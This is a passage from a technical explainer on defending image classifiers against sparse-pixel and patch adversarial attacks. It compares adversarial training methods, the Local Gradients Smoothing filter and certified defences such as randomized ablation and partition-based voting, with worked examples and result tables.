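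The clean part of the sTRADES loss also has a smoothing effect. Giving clean and perturbed images equal weight halves the term in the bound that depends on $\|\delta_1-\delta_2\|$. Mixing in the clean loss alone raised the robust accuracy of one-step sAT only from 0.0% to 2.6%, while soft labels alone raised it to 29.3%. One-step sTRADES reached 31.0%, and adding soft labels and noise raised this to 63.0%.

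The table compares this with 20-step training on CIFAR-10, again with 20 changed pixels. The Sparse-PGD column gives the result for the stronger of its two versions.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Ensemble | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sAT | 84.5% | 75.3% | 36.2% | 36.2% | 5 h 16 min |
| sTRADES | 89.8% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% | 5 h 30 min |
| sTRADES with soft labels and noise | 82.2% | 72.2% | 66.1% | 65.5% | 5 h 22 min |
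| Fast-LS-ℓ0 | 82.5% | 67.2% | 65.4% | 63.0% | 50 min |

Fast-LS-ℓ0 is 1.3 points more robust than sTRADES but 7.3 points less accurate on clean images, so its main advantage is speed. On ImageNet-100 it took 44 hours, compared with 325 for sAT.

It also seems to suffer less from gradient masking. Sparse-PGD alone comes within 4.2 points of the ensemble on this model, compared with 20 points on sTRADES. But all of these attacks change scattered pixels, and changing squares of pixels might lower its score, as it did for sTRADES.

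### Filtering out noisy regions

A filter alters the image before classification and leaves the network unchanged. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2018) describes one designed for visible patches such as the LaVAN noise squares. It detects strong image gradients, which are large differences between neighbouring pixel values. Unlike the input gradient, image gradients do not depend on the classifier. A sharp edge has a large image gradient even if changing it would not affect the output.

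The filter has three steps:

1. At each pixel, combine the horizontal difference $a$ and the vertical difference $b$ into $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. Rescale the results to run from 0 to 1 across the image, and call them $g$.
2. Divide the image into overlapping windows of 15 × 15 pixels. Set $g$ to zero in every window where its average is 0.1 or less.
3. Multiply each pixel by $1 - 2.3g$, or by zero if this is negative.

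A pixel with a value of 0.8 and $g = 0.2$ becomes 0.43, and any pixel with $g$ above about 0.43 turns black. Despite its name, the method therefore darkens noisy regions rather than blurring them.

Naseer and colleagues tested it with an Inception-V3 network on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The last column of the table gives the success rate, on 1,000 images, of an attacker who knows the filter and uses a 42 × 42 patch.

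| Filter | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with 42 × 42 patch | Accuracy with 60 × 60 patch | Success of informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 11.0% | 0.8% | 88% |
| Local Gradients Smoothing | 71.1% | 70.9% | 69.4% | 18% |
| Digital watermarking | 52.8% | 67.7% | 64.6% | 25.6% |
| Median filter | 70.6% | 63.9% | 59.8% | 75% |
| JPEG compression, quality 30 | 70.0% | 45.0% | 22.0% | 73.3% |

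A network defended by digital watermarking is more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. The defence locates the patch with a saliency map, which shows the parts of the image the network responds to. On a clean image, the map usually highlights the object itself, and the defence then damages it. Local Gradients Smoothing uses image gradients instead, which largely avoids this problem, and it lowers clean accuracy by only 4.6 points.

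The informed attacker uses Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, which applies the filter in the forward pass but computes the gradient as if the filter had returned the image unchanged. This approximation is reasonable for JPEG compression, which changes an image only slightly, but poor for a filter that turns much of the patch black. The 18% may therefore partly reflect a weak attack.

A stronger attacker could differentiate the first and third steps directly. They could also penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, so that the patch stays below the threshold of 0.1. The 18% is therefore a minimum for what an informed attacker can achieve.

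The filter is also unsuitable for scattered pixel changes. An isolated changed pixel affects the differences at no more than about five of a window's 225 positions, too few to raise the average to 0.1, so the filter would leave such a pixel untouched on a smooth background.

A defence can also reject a suspicious image instead of repairing it. *USAD* (2026), short for "Uncertainty-aware Statistical Adversarial Detection", presents a detector and tests it on perturbations from Sparse-PGD, covering 10 to 100 pixels, and from ℓ1-APGD. The detector caught all of them in nearly every setting while controlling the false-alarm rate. An attacker who knows the detector could try to fool it and the classifier together, which is a harder test.

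### Certificates from hidden pixels

A certificate is a proof that no change within a given budget can alter a prediction. It holds no matter how the attacker chooses the points, so a misleading gradient can't make the model look more robust than it is.

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, obtain one by hiding most of the image:

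1. Choose $s$ pixels at random and hide all the others.
2. Classify this copy with a network trained on such copies.
3. Repeat many times and output the class with the most votes.

The network needs to distinguish a hidden pixel from a black one. Levine and Feizi therefore store a grey value $v$ as the pair $(v, 1-v)$ and a hidden pixel as $(0, 0)$, which matches no shade of grey.

Suppose an attacker changes $k$ of the image's $d$ pixels. If a copy hides all of them, it is identical to the corresponding copy of the clean image and gets the same vote. The probability of this is

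$$\frac{\binom{d-k}{s}}{\binom{d}{s}} = \frac{d-s}{d}\cdot\frac{d-s-1}{d-1}\cdots\frac{d-s-k+1}{d-k+1}.$$

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. If each copy shows 45 of them, the probability that one particular pixel is hidden is 739/784, or 94.3%. The probability that eight particular pixels are all hidden is 62.2%, so an attacker who changes eight pixels can influence at most 37.8% of the votes. If the correct class has 90% of the votes on the clean image, it keeps at least 52.2% and still wins. The correct class needs more than 87.8% of the votes on the clean image to guarantee that it wins after any eight pixels are changed.

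Using more visible pixels raises accuracy but lets an attacker influence more votes. With 45 visible pixels, the vote classifies about 97% of digits correctly, but an attacker could influence more than half the votes by changing 12 pixels, so no digit can be guaranteed against a change of that size. With five visible pixels, the attacker influences far fewer votes, but accuracy drops to about 32%.

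Results are usually summarised by the median certified radius, the largest number of changed pixels for which at least half of the test images have a guarantee. Levine and Feizi reached 8 pixels on MNIST and 16 on ImageNet, compared with 4 on MNIST and 1 on ImageNet for an earlier method that used random noise. Sparse attacks on their MNIST classifier had to change a median of 31 pixels, so the certificate may be far below the true robustness.

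The guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong, because the method estimates vote shares from a random sample of copies. Certifying one prediction can take up to 100,000 copies.

### Larger and faster guarantees

*Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) derives a stronger guarantee for the same voting scheme. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*, replace the random copies with a fixed division of the pixels into many non-overlapping sets. They train a small model on each set, so a changed pixel can alter at most one vote.

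Suppose that 61 models vote, with 44 for "cat" and 17 for "dog". Each changed pixel can move at most one vote from cat to dog. After 13 changes, cat still leads by 31 to 30, so the prediction is guaranteed to stay the same if an attacker changes up to 13 pixels. This guarantee is certain rather than probable because nothing in the vote is random. It holds even if the attacker also changes the same pixels in every training image.

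Hammoudeh and Lowd report a median of 13 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 12 on MNIST with a refined version of this vote, compared with 10 on both for the improved form of randomised ablation. Their method was also up to 3,000 times faster.

*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) points out that the median captures only a small part of the full curve of certified accuracy. Two methods with the same median could certify very different shares of images at 5 or 20 pixels.

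### Certificates for one patch

A certificate for scattered points also covers every patch with that many pixels or fewer. A certificate for 13 changed pixels covers any 3 × 3 square, but not a 4 × 4 square, which has 16. Larger patches quickly exceed the number of pixels such certificates can cover.

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) tested ordinary randomised ablation against 5 × 5 patches on CIFAR-10. The method certified only 13.28% of images with 25 visible pixels, and none with 50 or more. This is because the probability that all 25 pixels in a patch are hidden is 54% with 25 visible pixels but only 28% with 50, so with 50 the attacker could influence most of the votes.

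This calculation allows for every possible set of 25 pixels, although a 5 × 5 patch has only 784 positions on the image. A certificate can use this fact if each copy shows a connected part of the image instead of scattered pixels. Suppose each copy shows a vertical band four columns wide, and bands that run off the right edge continue on the left. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 such copies, few enough to classify them all, so the result does not depend on chance. A patch five columns wide appears in at most eight of them. If the correct class has 25 of the 32 votes, it keeps at least 17 and wins.

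The guarantee applies only to perturbations of the assumed shape. If an attacker altered eight scattered pixels, one in every fourth column, at least one would appear in each of the 32 copies, and every vote could change.
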